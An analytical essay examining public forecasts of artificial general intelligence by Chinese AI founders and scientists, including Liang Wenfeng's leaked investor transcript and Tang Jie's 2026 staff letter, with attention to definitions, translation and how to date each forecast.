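# When Chinese AI Leaders and Scientists Expect Artificial General Intelligence

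## What counts as a forecast of AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Chinese company founders, institute directors and senior scientists have publicly estimated that it will arrive in anywhere from a few years to several decades, though some decline to name a date. Zhang Yaqin, who heads an AI institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, gave three estimates in one answer: about four years for informational intelligence, ten for physical intelligence and 15 to 20 for biological intelligence, according to a summary by the Tsinghua University PBC School of Finance.

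Zhang Yaqin gives three dates, and whether he counts as an optimist depends on which one a reader treats as the date of AGI. Other Chinese forecasts have a similar problem, so the definitions have to be discussed before the dates.

### AGI, superintelligence and the scaling route

A definition of AGI based on "most cognitive tasks" doesn't require physical skills, so a system could qualify without being able to load a dishwasher. Some speakers think this is too lenient because, for them, intelligence includes acting in the physical world.

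Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that exceeds people across most or all tasks. In practice, the term overlaps with AGI. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, describes general AI as the state in which computers reach or even exceed human skill at most or all tasks, which covers both. *How Far Are We From Artificial Superintelligence?* (2026), by Yang Yanqing of ShanghaiTech University and An Xu in Yicai Global, sets a far higher bar for ASI, reserving the term for a system that consistently outperforms the combined abilities of organisations with tens of thousands of top experts. A machine that beat every living individual at every desk job would meet the common definition of ASI but not this one.

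Most of the forecasts depend on expectations about large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in 2022. These models learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Developers then train them further, for instance to follow instructions or to solve problems whose answers a computer can check. Researchers found that a model's prediction error falls in a regular way as they increase its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. They call these patterns scaling laws.

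The scaling route is the view that larger language models, more data, more computing power and further training will lead to AGI. Scaling laws alone do not establish this, since they concern only prediction error. The view also assumes that better prediction will keep producing broader abilities until the model matches people at nearly everything. Hannas and colleagues note that many observers regard language models as "a, or the," pathway to general AI. These are quite different positions, because "a" pathway leaves room for others. Yang and An list four paths from AGI to ASI: scaling, new model architectures, AI systems that take over their own research and development, and large networks of cooperating AI agents. They think the four will probably reinforce one another, but warn that extra computing power could soon bring diminishing returns on open-ended scientific problems.

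### One Chinese term, several English ones

The Chinese term for AGI is 通用人工智能 (*tōngyòng réngōng zhìnéng*). The first two characters mean "general" or "general-purpose", and the last four mean "artificial intelligence". William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, two of the CSET analysts, told Mercy Kuo in an interview for *The Diplomat* that the researcher Pei Wang proposed the term. Ben Goertzel, the colleague they credit with popularising the English "AGI", later said he preferred Wang's word order but worried that people would misconstrue the abbreviation "GAI".

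Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* lists three translations of 通用人工智能 that translators choose between according to context: "artificial general intelligence", "general artificial intelligence" and "general-purpose artificial intelligence". The choice affects the tone of a policy document, but it can completely change the meaning of a forecast. Suppose an official says that China will have 通用人工智能 within five years. Translated as "AGI within five years", this is a bold claim that machines will match human minds. Translated as "general-purpose AI within five years", it is hardly a forecast, because a chatbot that translates, drafts letters and writes code arguably fits the description already.

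Official usage somewhat supports the weaker reading. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior decision-making body, called for attention to the development of 通用人工智能. Heide reports that the state-run *Economic Daily* then explained the term as an AI system with universality, autonomy, creativity and learning capability, a list that includes no comparison with people. CSET's translation of Yuan (2025) in *Song-Chun Zhu*, a news article about the institute director Zhu Songchun, uses "general purpose AI" throughout because, according to the translator's note, Chinese writers who use the term usually mean a broadly capable AI, not one that resembles human cognition.

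Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) examined hundreds of Chinese documents for *China's Advanced AI Research* and concluded that the Chinese term refers to more broadly capable AI, which may be below, at or above human level in some or all domains. They tried to avoid the English "AGI" because they disliked its association with the human mind. Yet in the interview with Kuo, Hannas and Chang dismissed the concern over the translation as a misconception. Their team had by then studied thousands of documents and found that Chinese writers use the two terms interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in parentheses after the Chinese.

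The two findings are in some tension, but both can be true, because a writer can use the terms interchangeably and mean something looser than human parity by both. If that is right, the term "AGI" in a Chinese text does not show what level of ability the speaker has in mind.

The translation is still disputed. In a LessWrong discussion titled *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*, one participant answered that "general-purpose artificial intelligence" was the better translation. Another post there, *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI*, cites the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on the same ambiguity. He was discussing government policy and found little evidence of a top-down Chinese effort to build AGI. The ambiguity is probably less of a problem in statements by company founders, who often use the English abbreviation themselves, though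 some remains.

### Who speaks, and what to write down

Four groups make these forecasts. Start-up founders, such as Tang Jie of Zhipu and Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI, run young companies that build language models. Heads of large companies, such as Robin Li of the search firm Baidu, develop AI alongside an established business. Institute directors, such as Zhu of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, lead research centres. Academicians hold the country's highest scientific title, as members of the Chinese Academy of Sciences or the Chinese Academy of Engineering. The groups overlap, since Zhang Yaqin is both an academician and an institute president, according to Tsinghua University PBC School of Finance's *Min Zhu and Zhang Ya-Qin Discuss the “AI+” Era* (2025).

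Comparing two forecasts requires six facts about each: the date, the horizon (the number of years the speaker gives), the threshold for AGI, the speaker's stated confidence, the occasion and the quality of the source.

The date and the horizon together give an implied date, by simple addition. Zhang Yaqin's three horizons, counted from 2025, become 2029, 2035 and 2040 to 2045. Open-ended phrases need more care. Robin Li's estimate, "more than ten years", dates from 2024:

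implied date > 2024 + 10 = 2034

Li's answer gives 2034 as the earliest date for AGI but sets no latest date. It is consistent with AGI arriving in 2036, in 2090, or never. Listing his forecast as "2034" treats the earliest date he allows as the date he expects, and makes him look far more definite than he was. His answer also cannot be included in an average, because it gives no expected date. If he had said "within ten years" on the same day, 2034 would have been the latest date, and AGI could have arrived at any time before then.

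Chinese AI leaders and scientists set very different thresholds for AGI. etnet's *智譜創始人唐傑︰未來兩年戰略性投入四大核心引擎* reports an internal letter in which Tang Jie defines the mark of AGI as the ability to create original knowledge on the level of the theory of relativity, a standard very few humans have ever met. Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* reproduces an interview in which Zhu Songchun says the first AGI agent already exists. He is referring to his institute's "Tong Tong", a simulated child whose environment has grown from one small room to an apartment, and later to a kindergarten and a virtual town. He also says that most people at companies who talk about AGI use the word to raise funds. A forecast of "AGI by 2030" would therefore predict relativity-level discoveries under Tang's definition, while Zhu's threshold has, by his account, already been met.

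Speakers most often leave out how confident they are. When Zhang Yaqin says "about four years", he could mean that AGI is more likely than not by then, or that four years is his best single guess, with a wide spread on both sides. He gives no probability, so it is unclear which he means. A survey can ask for a probability directly, although the wording of the question affects the answers.

The occasion matters because people speak differently to investors, students and journalists, and it also explains some refusals to give a date. On 30 September 2025, while launching a new language model, Zhipu's chief executive Zhang Peng said that superintelligence was too vague to pin to a timeline. He added that reaching or exceeding human intelligence by 2030 might mean surpassing people in one or several respects while falling far short in many others. Free Malaysia Today's *China’s Zhipu AI says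 full artificial superintelligence unlikely by 2030* (2025) still put a year in the headline. His remark belongs in the record as a refusal to date superintelligence, with his comment about 2030 attached.

The best source for a forecast is a full transcript in the original language, and each step away from it loses something. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) is a good secondary source, an English version of a Beijing summit where Tang, Yang Zhilin and researchers from Alibaba and Tencent spoke in January 2026, but its editors cut the 40-page Chinese transcript by half. Florida Money News' *Elon Musk predicts smarter-than-humans AI in 2 years* is a weaker source. It summarizes Li's remark briefly and gives no date, so the reader has to work out the year from Musk's forecast, which is given both as two years away and as 2026.

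### A robot milestone that is not AGI

On 22 October 2026 Wang Xingxing, the founder of the humanoid-robot maker Unitree, said that a major breakthrough in physical AI could arrive within one to three years, and that embodied AI, meaning AI that acts through a robot or other body, might have its "ChatGPT moment" as early as 2027 (Global Times 2026, citing the Singapore newspaper *Lianhe Zaobao*). These predictions are about physical AI rather than AGI, so they do not belong in a list of Chinese AGI forecasts, where 2027 would be among the earliest dates.

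China Daily's *Unitree chief says humanoid AI's 'ChatGPT moment' arriving in 1-2 yrs* (2026) defines a "ChatGPT moment" as the point at which a technology moves from concept to widespread adoption. Unlike most AGI forecasters, Wang gives a measurable threshold. Robots should complete about 80 percent of tasks in 80 percent of unfamiliar settings, with only voice or text instructions.

This is hard because the robot has to cope with a home or workshop it has never seen, understand an ordinary request and carry it out physically. Wang sees the physical execution as the main obstacle. In Global Times' *Humanoid robots may reach 'ChatGPT moment' in about two to three years* (2026), he describes a robot that reaches for an object and seems almost to have it, but fails because it cannot correct the final small error.

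But the measure leaves out nearly everything in the definition of AGI. It does not test scientific research, legal argument, software or any other work done without a body. It does not compare robots with people, and a person who failed at one household task in five would not be a sensible benchmark for human ability. It also excludes the remaining fifth of settings. A robot that just met the standard and failed every task in those settings would complete 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent, of tasks overall, if all settings count equally. The measure has no requirement for speed or cost either. Either milestone could come first. A language model might match people at desk work before robots can reliably handle a cup, or a robot might pass Wang's test while being poor at mathematics.

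The confusion is easy to make because Wang ties his date to language models. At the opening of the Shanghai industry fair on 12 October, he credited OpenAI's GPT-6 with bringing the turning point closer and said that GPT-7, which he expects next year, might completely solve the current bottlenecks in embodied intelligence. These remarks show that he rates the models highly, but they don't include a date for AGI.

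His robot forecast also shows why the date of a statement must be recorded. He gave the same time horizon at the World Robot Conference in August 2025, according to Insider.gr's *Unitree*, which took the remark from Bloomberg.

| Date of speaking | Occasion | Stated horizon | Implied date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | World Robot Conference, Beijing | 1–3 years | 2026–2028 | Insider.gr |
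| 20 August 2026 | World Robot Conference, Beijing | 2–3 years, or 5–10 at the slowest | 2028–2029, or 2031–2036 | China Daily |
| 12 October 2026 | Industry fair, Shanghai | 1–2 years | 2027–2028 | China Daily |
| 22 October 2026 | Unitree partner conference, Hangzhou | 1–3 years | 2027–2029 | Global Times |

The forecast remained "one to three years" over fourteen months, so the period it covers moved a year later. The August 2026 speech came one day after Unitree's stock-market debut, when the shares closed 460 percent up, and the last forecast was made at the company's own event. A day before that event, Unitree warned investors that the humanoid industry was still in the early stages of commercialisation and that its shares traded at 388 times earnings, against an industry average of about 40.

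In June 2026 Zhang Yaqin used the same phrase with a longer timeline, putting physical AI's ChatGPT-style breakthrough around five years away (Yicai Global, *'ChatGPT Moment' for Physical AI Is About Five Years Away, Expert Says*). This is not a forecast of AGI either, and it is hard to say how far he and Wang disagree without a shared measure of that breakthrough.

Secondary reports alone can widen such gaps. In August, Wang gave a range of two to ten years. Global Times put two to three years in its headline, while *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots may be years from* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) stressed how far off the moment still was. In October, TechRadar's *Unitree CEO says robotics breakthrough could happen in 2027* (2026) described Wang's August view as being that the moment "could take a decade to arrive", the far end of his slowest case.

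## When does DeepSeek's founder expect AGI?

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Hangzhou start-up DeepSeek, has publicly estimated the time to AGI once, telling an interviewer in July 2024 that it could take two, five or ten years. Less than two years later, in an almost four-hour meeting with investors, he described the route to AGI in far more detail but gave no date, although timing came up three times.

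Liang rarely speaks publicly, so these statements make up most of the record. By January 2025 he had given two media interviews, both to the Chinese outlet Waves, according to *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a Reuters report published by Fidelity. His remarks to the investors are known only from a leaked transcript, which DeepSeek has not confirmed.

### A conjecture about language

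DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang founded in 2015 and that trades using mathematical models. In May 2023 High-Flyer announced that its new company would work on human-level AI, and the journalist Yu Lili (于丽丽) asked him why a fund would do that. He answered, in Yu's *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), that AGI was probably one of the hardest things left to try, so his team needed to work out how to do it and didn't need a reason why. He doubted he could find a commercial reason, since basic research pays back so little.

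The fund already owned graphics processors, the chips used to train AI. It had about 100 in 2015, 1,000 in 2019 and around 10,000 by 2021. Liang said that a few would have been enough for investing, and that curiosity about what AI could do drove most of the purchases.

He also wanted to test a hypothesis. He suggested that human thinking may be a process of language, so that people who believe they are thinking are really putting sentences together in their heads. If so, human-like AGI could emerge from a language model. He called such models "probably a necessary step" and planned to add vision later. This is a weaker claim than the one behind the scaling route, because language models could be necessary for AGI without being sufficient.

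Liang gave no date for AGI in this interview, but he predicted that large companies and start-ups would all have their own language models by 2024. He also predicted that start-ups would have opportunities to build applications at any point over the following 20 years.

### "Two, five, or ten years"

The second Waves interview appeared on 17 July 2024, after DeepSeek's cheap V2 model had set off a price war among Chinese AI companies. The interviewer asks how long AGI will take and about DeepSeek's roadmap. In ChinaTalk's English version, *Deepseek*, Liang answers that it could be "two, five, or ten years" and that in any case it will happen "in our lifetimes". He adds that even people inside the company don't agree on a roadmap.

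Counted from July 2024, Liang's horizons of two, five and ten years give 2026, 2029 and 2034. He attached no probability to any of them, so they should not be treated as a range with a midpoint. Averaging them gives early 2030, a date he never mentioned. He presented only "in our lifetimes" as certain, and since he was born in the 1980s, that allows for AGI in the 2060s. Listing his forecast as "two to ten years" omits this limit.

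He did not define AGI either. The nearest thing to a threshold is the phrase "human-level" in High-Flyer's announcement of the year before.

The research plan was more definite, with what he called real bets on mathematics and code, multimodality (models that handle images and other material besides text), and natural language itself. He chose mathematics and code because they resemble the board game Go. A computer can check every answer, so a system might teach itself to a high level without people marking its work. He said that multimodality and contact with the real human world "might also be a requirement for AGI", and that DeepSeek remained open to different possibilities.

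Asked whether OpenAI's failure so far to produce GPT-5 meant that scaling was running out, Liang Wenfeng said he was "relatively optimistic". But he objected that Chinese companies treated scaling laws as if they could simply wait for progress to arrive. He estimated that the best Chinese work needed twice the computing power of the best international work because of weaker model design and training, and that less efficient use of data doubled this to four times. DeepSeek studied new architectures to close that gap. He considered the bans on shipments of advanced chips a bigger problem than money.

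### The leaked transcript

By May 2026 DeepSeek was taking outside money for the first time. The round raised more than 50 billion yuan (about US$7.4 billion), including 20 billion from Liang himself, according to the introduction to Sinocism's (2026) edited translation of his online meeting with investors. A purported transcript of the meeting began to circulate as a PDF in late July.

There is good evidence that the meeting took place. EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026) reports that the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily obtained a record of a session lasting three hours and 44 minutes. An institution involved in the investment told the newspaper that the meeting had happened and that the contents seemed credible. DeepSeek did not reply to the newspaper's questions, and Feng (2026), in *Low profile, high AI ambition*, reported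 no official confirmation. On 22 May, two days after the date on one English version and two months before the leak, TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) reported that Liang was telling investors AGI research came before commercialisation. This supports the transcript's general theme, but not any particular sentence in it.

Liang's reported reaction also suggests that the leak is genuine. *The DeepSeek Thesis*, published by ChinaTalk, says he was so furious about the leak that he paused a new funding round. He could more easily have denied a forgery.

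The wording is much less certain. The English version that EconoTimes describes was transcribed automatically and then organised with AI, and its compilers warn that names and numbers may be wrong. The Low Down (2026), a newsletter from the consultancy Momentum Works, translated only selected questions and answers. The fullest version discussed here is a Chinese text on the investment site Gelonghui, which carries a note that neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed it.

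Some of the errors are visible. In one exchange, an investor asks about catching up with "MILES", or reaching the level of "Office" and "MIS". The Low Down explains "MILES" as DeepSeek's in-house training software. More likely, the transcription software misheard Mythos and Opus, two of Anthropic's models. Another investor's question about whether a future DeepSeek model will match "O4.7" supports this reading. It would also make sense of Liang's answer, which treats matching Opus as a fairly certain target and matching Mythos as only a goal.

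So the transcript is a reasonable guide to arguments that Liang repeats at length and a poor one to any isolated name or figure.

### The staircase

In the Gelonghui text, Liang describes progress in AI as a staircase, with each step resting on the ones below. Language models came first. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in stages before it answers, was the step for 2025. The step for 2026 is agents, systems that carry out tasks over many actions. Agents use chain of thought, and chain of thought uses the language model, so in his view none of the earlier work is wasted.

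Each step also has a limit. He says chain of thought took models past the best humans in olympiad mathematics and programming but did not produce AGI. He expects agents to reach a limit too, solving every problem that agents can solve but still being unable to replace an employee.

Today's models lack continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring knowledge and skill after training. Their internal settings stay fixed once training ends. Liang accepts that such a model already beats people when it has a clear problem, full instructions and the complete context, but he objects that real work almost never comes that way.

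He gives the example of a new employee, who spends about two months getting to know a company. After that the boss can say "ask Xiao Wang to come over", and the employee knows who Xiao Wang is. A model needs to be told Xiao Wang's job, where he is, how to find him and what to be careful about when approaching him before it can do the errand, and nobody can write out everything a colleague knows. A model that could spend the same two months learning could take over the job.

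The weakest part of Liang's argument is probably the claim that nobody can supply the context. Companies' messages, calendars and staff lists already contain much of what a newcomer picks up, and an agent that searched them could identify Xiao Wang without learning anything in Liang's sense. Liang doesn't address this in the transcript. Search would help less with skills that people acquire through practice and that nobody writes down, so a narrower form of his argument may still hold. But if good search and long memory can provide most of what agents need, agents can do more without that kind of learning than he thinks.

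### Why continual learning comes before the rest

Liang expects that once a model can learn continually, it will be able to do everything people can do, including research on its own successor. Such research is called recursive self-improvement, which Tang Jie of Zhipu has also discussed. One investor equated it with continual learning, remarking that researchers abroad call continual learning "recursive improvement". Liang treats them as separate, with continual learning making recursive self-improvement possible.

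He calls this stage the "singularity" but then takes the word back, saying that earlier prophets imagined a sudden break, whereas he expects a long, gradual change. When an investor asked whether that meant there was no critical point, he agreed, but added that progress would be non-linear because AI can speed up AI research. Progress can be non-linear without a critical point. If, to use invented figures, each new model made researchers 20 percent more productive than the last one did, they would be about two and a half times as productive after five models (1.2⁵ ≈ 2.5), without a sudden jump at any one model.

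DeepSeek already works on this principle. Liang says its first aim for each new model is to make it useful to DeepSeek's own researchers, because that speeds up work on the next one. The models don't yet work autonomously, but he is certain that his team needs AI's help to reach AGI. A weak form of the self-improvement step has therefore begun before anyone has solved continual learning, which somewhat blurs the order of the steps in his staircase. That order probably makes most sense as a claim about when self-improvement can run without people.

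Embodied AI, which would do housework and care for the elderly, comes last. Liang thinks it is eventually unavoidable because ordinary people need food, clothing and shelter more than they need a computer. He puts it last mainly because that is easier for DeepSeek. Building it by hand now would be exhausting, whereas a model that had learned to improve itself could do most of the work. He calls this an ideal roadmap and his company's own guess, and says that others may reasonably disagree. Wang Xingxing of Unitree, by contrast, hopes for a breakthrough in robots as early as 2027.

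One passage in The Low Down's English selection confuses this order. In it, Liang says that once continual learning is solved, "general intelligence follows easily", and that building general intelligence by hand is tiring, bitter and labour-intensive. The Chinese text on Gelonghui also has "general intelligence" there. But earlier in the meeting he had used nearly the same words about embodied intelligence, so "general intelligence" is probably a transcription or editing error for "embodied intelligence". Without that correction, DeepSeek seems to be putting off general intelligence itself, which would make little sense for a company that names AGI as its goal.

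### What scaling can and cannot do

Liang says in the transcript that he believes in scaling and sees no ceiling to it. Although Silicon Valley may talk of one, Chinese companies have never had enough computing power to get near it. He compares models by their active parameters, the part of the network that runs for each piece of text. He estimates that the largest American models activate about 800 billion and the largest Chinese ones a few tens of billions. Training a model of the American size would take some 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's newest, not counting the chips needed for research. DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 older Nvidia chips. The Standard, carrying a Reuters summary of the leak, also reported that he saw computing power as the biggest constraint.

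An investor then asked whether scaling language models further would be enough to reach the self-improving stage. Liang replied only that he had seen no upper limit so far. Elsewhere in the meeting, he said a model must be able to learn continually before it deserves to be called the next generation. Until then, DeepSeek can make its models cheaper, better and faster.

Few people at DeepSeek were working on continual learning. About half of the core research staff were labelling data, the slow work of preparing high-quality examples for training, and Liang said that solving AI at the present stage came down to this. He saw no contradiction, because he thought continual learning needed ideas more than chips or staff. He compared it to a lucky dip, in which anyone can reach in and nobody knows who will draw the prize.

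### Three questions about time

The comparison with a lucky dip may explain why Liang gave the investors no date. One investor asked for a timeline for a breakthrough in continual learning. Liang replied that the whole world was working on it, and that it was a problem rather than a single technology and would probably need many methods. Another investor asked about the greatest technical difficulty and when it would be overcome. Liang said the difficulty was that nobody had found a method that really worked, and that DeepSeek had several promising ideas but had not got any of them to work.

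The Low Down includes both of these exchanges but omits the third and most direct one, which is in Gelonghui's text. Late in the session, Liang read out a written question asking how much longer AGI would take and whether Chinese hardware could catch up in that time. He replied that under the present approach, Chinese AI could draw roughly level with foreign AI in one or two years, perhaps even during 2026. But he said this would not be AGI, which in his view must at least be able to learn continually. He expected chip production to remain a bottleneck through 2028 but doubted that it would still be one after five years.

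In the answer, "one or two years" refers to catching up with foreign models and "five years" to the supply of Chinese chips, so neither is a forecast of AGI.

Still, he told the investors that DeepSeek would certainly achieve AGI as long as the team stayed together. Other setbacks, he said, could delay it by perhaps a year but not prevent it.

Even if he had named a year, its meaning would have been unclear, because he described AGI in different ways during the meeting. He described it as a system that can at least learn continually, as one that can help produce the next version of the model, and, once AI is embodied, as one that can produce the next robot. DeepSeek's models already meet the second definition if "help" is read loosely.

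### What changed between 2024 and 2026

| Date | Timing of AGI | Route | The physical world | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | None given | Language models, probably a necessary step | Vision to be added later | 于 |
| July 2024 | 2, 5 or 10 years; "in our lifetimes" | Three bets, no agreed roadmap | Possibly a requirement for AGI | ChinaTalk |
| May 2026 | None given, though asked | Agents, continual learning, then self-improvement | Embodied AI last | Gelonghui |

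AGI remained the goal throughout, and products and revenue were much lower priorities. Liang also continued to favour open models, believe in scaling and blame the shortage of chips for DeepSeek's lag behind American companies.

Liang Wenfeng's roadmap to AGI became much more definite between 2024, when DeepSeek had no agreed view of the path, and 2026, when he called it fairly clear. In 2024 multimodality was one of his three main bets, but he now treats it as a component, as he does search. He no longer includes world models, which simulate how an environment behaves, in the main path. In 2024 he thought AGI might require contact with the real world, but he now expects that contact to come after AGI.

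Liang became less specific about when AGI might arrive. In 2024 he gave possible timelines of two, five and ten years, but he did not repeat them later. The two-year timeline ended in July 2026, the month of the leak, and Liang had said in May that a necessary part of AGI was still missing. The five-year and ten-year timelines remain possible.

Liang may now expect AGI later, since he has identified an obstacle that nobody knows how to remove. He may also expect it sooner, because he now sees one main obstacle where before he had three bets and no agreed plan, and he thinks AI will accelerate the research. ChinaTalk observes that he doesn't sound as if he is racing against time, which could reflect a long horizon or just patience. A start-up seeking billions of yuan has an obvious reason to promise investors an early date, but according to the transcript he did not offer one.

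## What do the founders of the other model start-ups expect?

The leaders of Zhipu, a Beijing company also known as Z.ai, talk about AGI in public far more often than Liang Wenfeng does, but they are no more willing to predict when it will arrive. Zhang Peng, the chief executive, has discussed 2030 mainly to question what other people mean by it. Tang Jie, the founder and chief scientist, has given dates for a new research paradigm and an investment plan, but he gave no year for AGI in either his January 2026 conference talk or his letter to staff that July.

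Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua University in 2019, and Tang is still a professor there. The company listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026.

### Zhang Peng and the year 2030

On 30 September 2025, a week after Sam Altman of OpenAI had predicted that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade, Zhang declined to say when it would. Zhang thought that by 2030 AI might be ahead of people "in one or several aspects" but would probably still be far behind in many.

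In the second half of that sentence, Zhang forecasts that AI in 2030 will probably still be far worse than people at many things. The first half predicts almost nothing, because AI had surpassed people "in one or several aspects" long before Zhang spoke. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and another beat one of the best Go players in 2016.

Even that doesn't strictly exclude AGI by 2030, because a system could match people on most cognitive tasks and remain far behind on many others, especially if Zhang's "areas" included physical skills. His answer suggests he doubted AGI would arrive by then, but he was asked about superintelligence and did not say so.

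Free Malaysia Today began its report with the possibility of superintelligence by 2030, limited to some abilities. By the usual definition, a system that beats people only in some respects is not a superintelligence, so Zhang was more likely saying that anything announced as superintelligence in 2030 would fall well short of it.

His company, Zhipu, had filed papers in April for a stock-market listing on the mainland, so he had some reason to be bolder. But he acknowledged that Zhipu would not yet compete directly with American models for consumer subscriptions.

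### The AGI-Next summit

Tsinghua and Zhipu held the AGI-Next summit in Beijing on 10 January 2026, two days after Zhipu's listing. According to Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026), the summit was initiated by a Tsinghua laboratory for foundation models (large general models that companies build products on). According to ChinaTalk's translation, Tang convened it.

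Tang, Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI and Lin Junyang of Alibaba gave talks. Tang and Lin then joined a panel with Yao Shunyu of Tencent, who took part remotely, and Yang Qiang of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. The academician Zhang Bo closed the event. DeepSeek did not attend. The Chinese technology account Cyber Zen Heart published the transcript that ChinaTalk abridged, and Geopolitechs published its own English version of the panel.

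Li Guangmi, the moderator, asked the panel how model companies were specialising, what the next paradigm would be, what to expect of agents, and how likely a Chinese company was to lead the world in three to five years. The date of AGI was not one of his topics, despite the event's name.

### Tang Jie on the price of scaling

Tang warned against complacency in his talk. Chinese companies had released many open models, which anyone can download, and some people concluded from this that China had overtaken America. Tang thought the gap "might still be widening", because most American models are closed and comparing only open models overstates China's position. In Geopolitechs's slightly milder translation, the gap may not have narrowed. Tang hedged the claim in both translations and offered no measurement of the gap.

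On the panel he explained why he expected simple scaling to become a poor investment. A developer might have gone from 10 terabytes of training data to 30 in early 2025, he said, and might go on to 100. There would still be gains, but they could be very small for the one or two billion (dollars, in Geopolitechs' translation) a company might spend. He said much the same of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. It had brought large gains when it took off in 2024, but adding more of it now brought smaller ones.

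His data figures show how this happens. Suppose that every tripling of data improves a model by the same amount, which is roughly the kind of pattern that scaling laws describe. The step from 10 to 30 terabytes triples the data and takes 20 extra terabytes. The step from 30 to 100 slightly more than triples it and takes 70. The second step therefore needs 3.5 times as much new data as the first for a gain only about 10 percent larger:

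log(100/30) ÷ log(30/10) ≈ 1.10

Tang proposed that developers measure "intelligence efficiency", the additional intelligence they get from each unit of investment. The idea is sensible but hard to apply. Intelligence has no agreed unit, so a company could choose whichever test score made its spending look good.

The translations differ on how harshly he judged scaling. In Geopolitechs' version, he calls brute-force scaling the dumbest way to raise the upper limit of intelligence, though he says it still brings value. ChinaTalk also uses "dumbest", but there he immediately adds that scaling brings gains and does raise the limit. Neither version implies that he thinks scaling has stopped working, and in his talk he put continued scaling first on his list for 2026.

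### The paradigm he expected in 2026

In the same talk, Tang listed abilities that people have and current models lack. They included combining sight, sound and touch into a single perception, as well as memory and continual learning. He also listed reflection and self-awareness, which he called very difficult but worth exploring.

Tang was vague about how much closer each step would bring AI to human ability. He said that knowledge memory and continual learning together might make machines "just a little bit stronger than humans". Combined perception would let AI carry out long tasks on phones and computers, which would amount to doing a whole job. Only then could it enter the physical world through robots. Liang later put robots last too, but he treated images and sound as a component of the system, while Tang made them a priority for the year.

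Tang made his only firm prediction with a date on the panel, where he was confident that a new paradigm, meaning a new basic way of producing intelligence, would emerge in 2026. His candidates were continual learning, memory and multimodality. He argued that university researchers, who used to have almost no advanced chips, now had enough to work on such problems, and that innovation tends to come when people are investing heavily and efficiency becomes the bottleneck. According to ChinaTalk, he hoped Zhipu would make the breakthrough but admitted that it might not.

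His two reasons explain why people would look for a new paradigm and who could do so, but they don't show that one could be found within a year. He also didn't say what would count as a new paradigm, which makes the prediction hard to check. Yao raised this difficulty on the same panel, asking what a self-learning system would have to do before people believed in it. Even a clear success would not have been AGI, which Tang said in his talk would need very long-term investment.

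### The letter of July 2026

Six months later Zhipu's market value had risen about tenfold since its listing, having passed one trillion Hong Kong dollars in June. On 11 July Tang sent his staff the letter in which he sets the relativity standard for AGI. Wallstreetcn's *智谱创始人唐杰发布内部信* (2026) prints the letter in full.

In the letter, he defines AGI as the sum of all human intelligence, rather than the intelligence of any one genius. He calls this definition plain but harsh, and he treats the relativity standard as the only measure of whether AGI has been reached. His AGI is a higher bar than what most people mean by superintelligence, since a machine could outperform every individual at most tasks without matching humanity as a whole. Yet he places superintelligence after AGI.

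The confusion gets worse when he borrows an argument from a Google DeepMind report on the path from AGI to ASI. The argument is that superintelligence could emerge from sheer numbers, even if no single model ever rose above human level. If the number of AGI systems running in the world grew tenfold every year, it would reach 100 million after five years, which implies a start of about 1,000. Tang adds that these systems would think a hundred times more efficiently and copy experience to each other at no cost. Taken literally, that is the work of 10 billion people:

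100 million × 100 = 10 billion

This is more than the world's population. Counting copies is a crude way to measure their combined intelligence, and copies of one model would share its blind spots. But by Tang's own definition, AGI begins at roughly the point where DeepMind's scenario reaches ASI. He seems to use "AGI" for human-level systems when he retells the argument and for something far greater when he defines the term, so a year for AGI would have needed a note on which meaning he intended.

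Tang names three "mountains" on the way to AGI:

- **Long tasks:** a model plans and carries out work that lasts weeks, months or even years.
- **Autonomous agent systems:** groups of agents cooperate around the clock, up to the point of running a whole company without staff.
- **Self-evolution:** models write code, prepare their own data and train themselves.

He says that the last has already taken shape in part, and calls it the hardest and the most tempting.

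In July he also took a different view of the problems he had listed in January. He writes that memory, continual learning and self-judgement, once thought to need a new paradigm, are gradually ceasing to be problems. Models that can read very long texts and look things up come close to having memory. Developers release new versions so often that the releases themselves approach continual learning.

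Liang had told investors two months earlier that nobody had found a method of continual learning that really worked. He and Tang probably mean different things by the term. A new version every few months can include what its developers have gathered in the meantime, but it doesn't learn who Xiao Wang is by spending two months in his office. For Tang's version to satisfy Liang, the company using the model would have to repeatedly feed its own experience back into training, cheaply enough to be worth doing. If Tang is right that frequent updates are enough, the obstacle that kept Liang from naming a date is much smaller than Liang thinks. The only evidence Tang gives for this in the letter is the general trend.

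In January he had predicted that a new paradigm would emerge in 2026, but by July he was arguing that existing methods were beginning to solve some of the problems it was meant to address. This could be read as quietly withdrawing the forecast, or as claiming that the new paradigm had arrived piece by piece.

In the letter, Tang announces a "Touch High" plan under which Zhipu will invest strategically for two years in long tasks, autonomous agents, fully self-training systems and safety. The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with Touch High Plan* presents this as a choice of AGI over short-term commercial gains. Two years from July 2026 is July 2028, but Tang describes the aim as the next high ground on the way to AGI, so 2028 is when the planned investment ends, not a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

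### From self-training to recursive self-improvement

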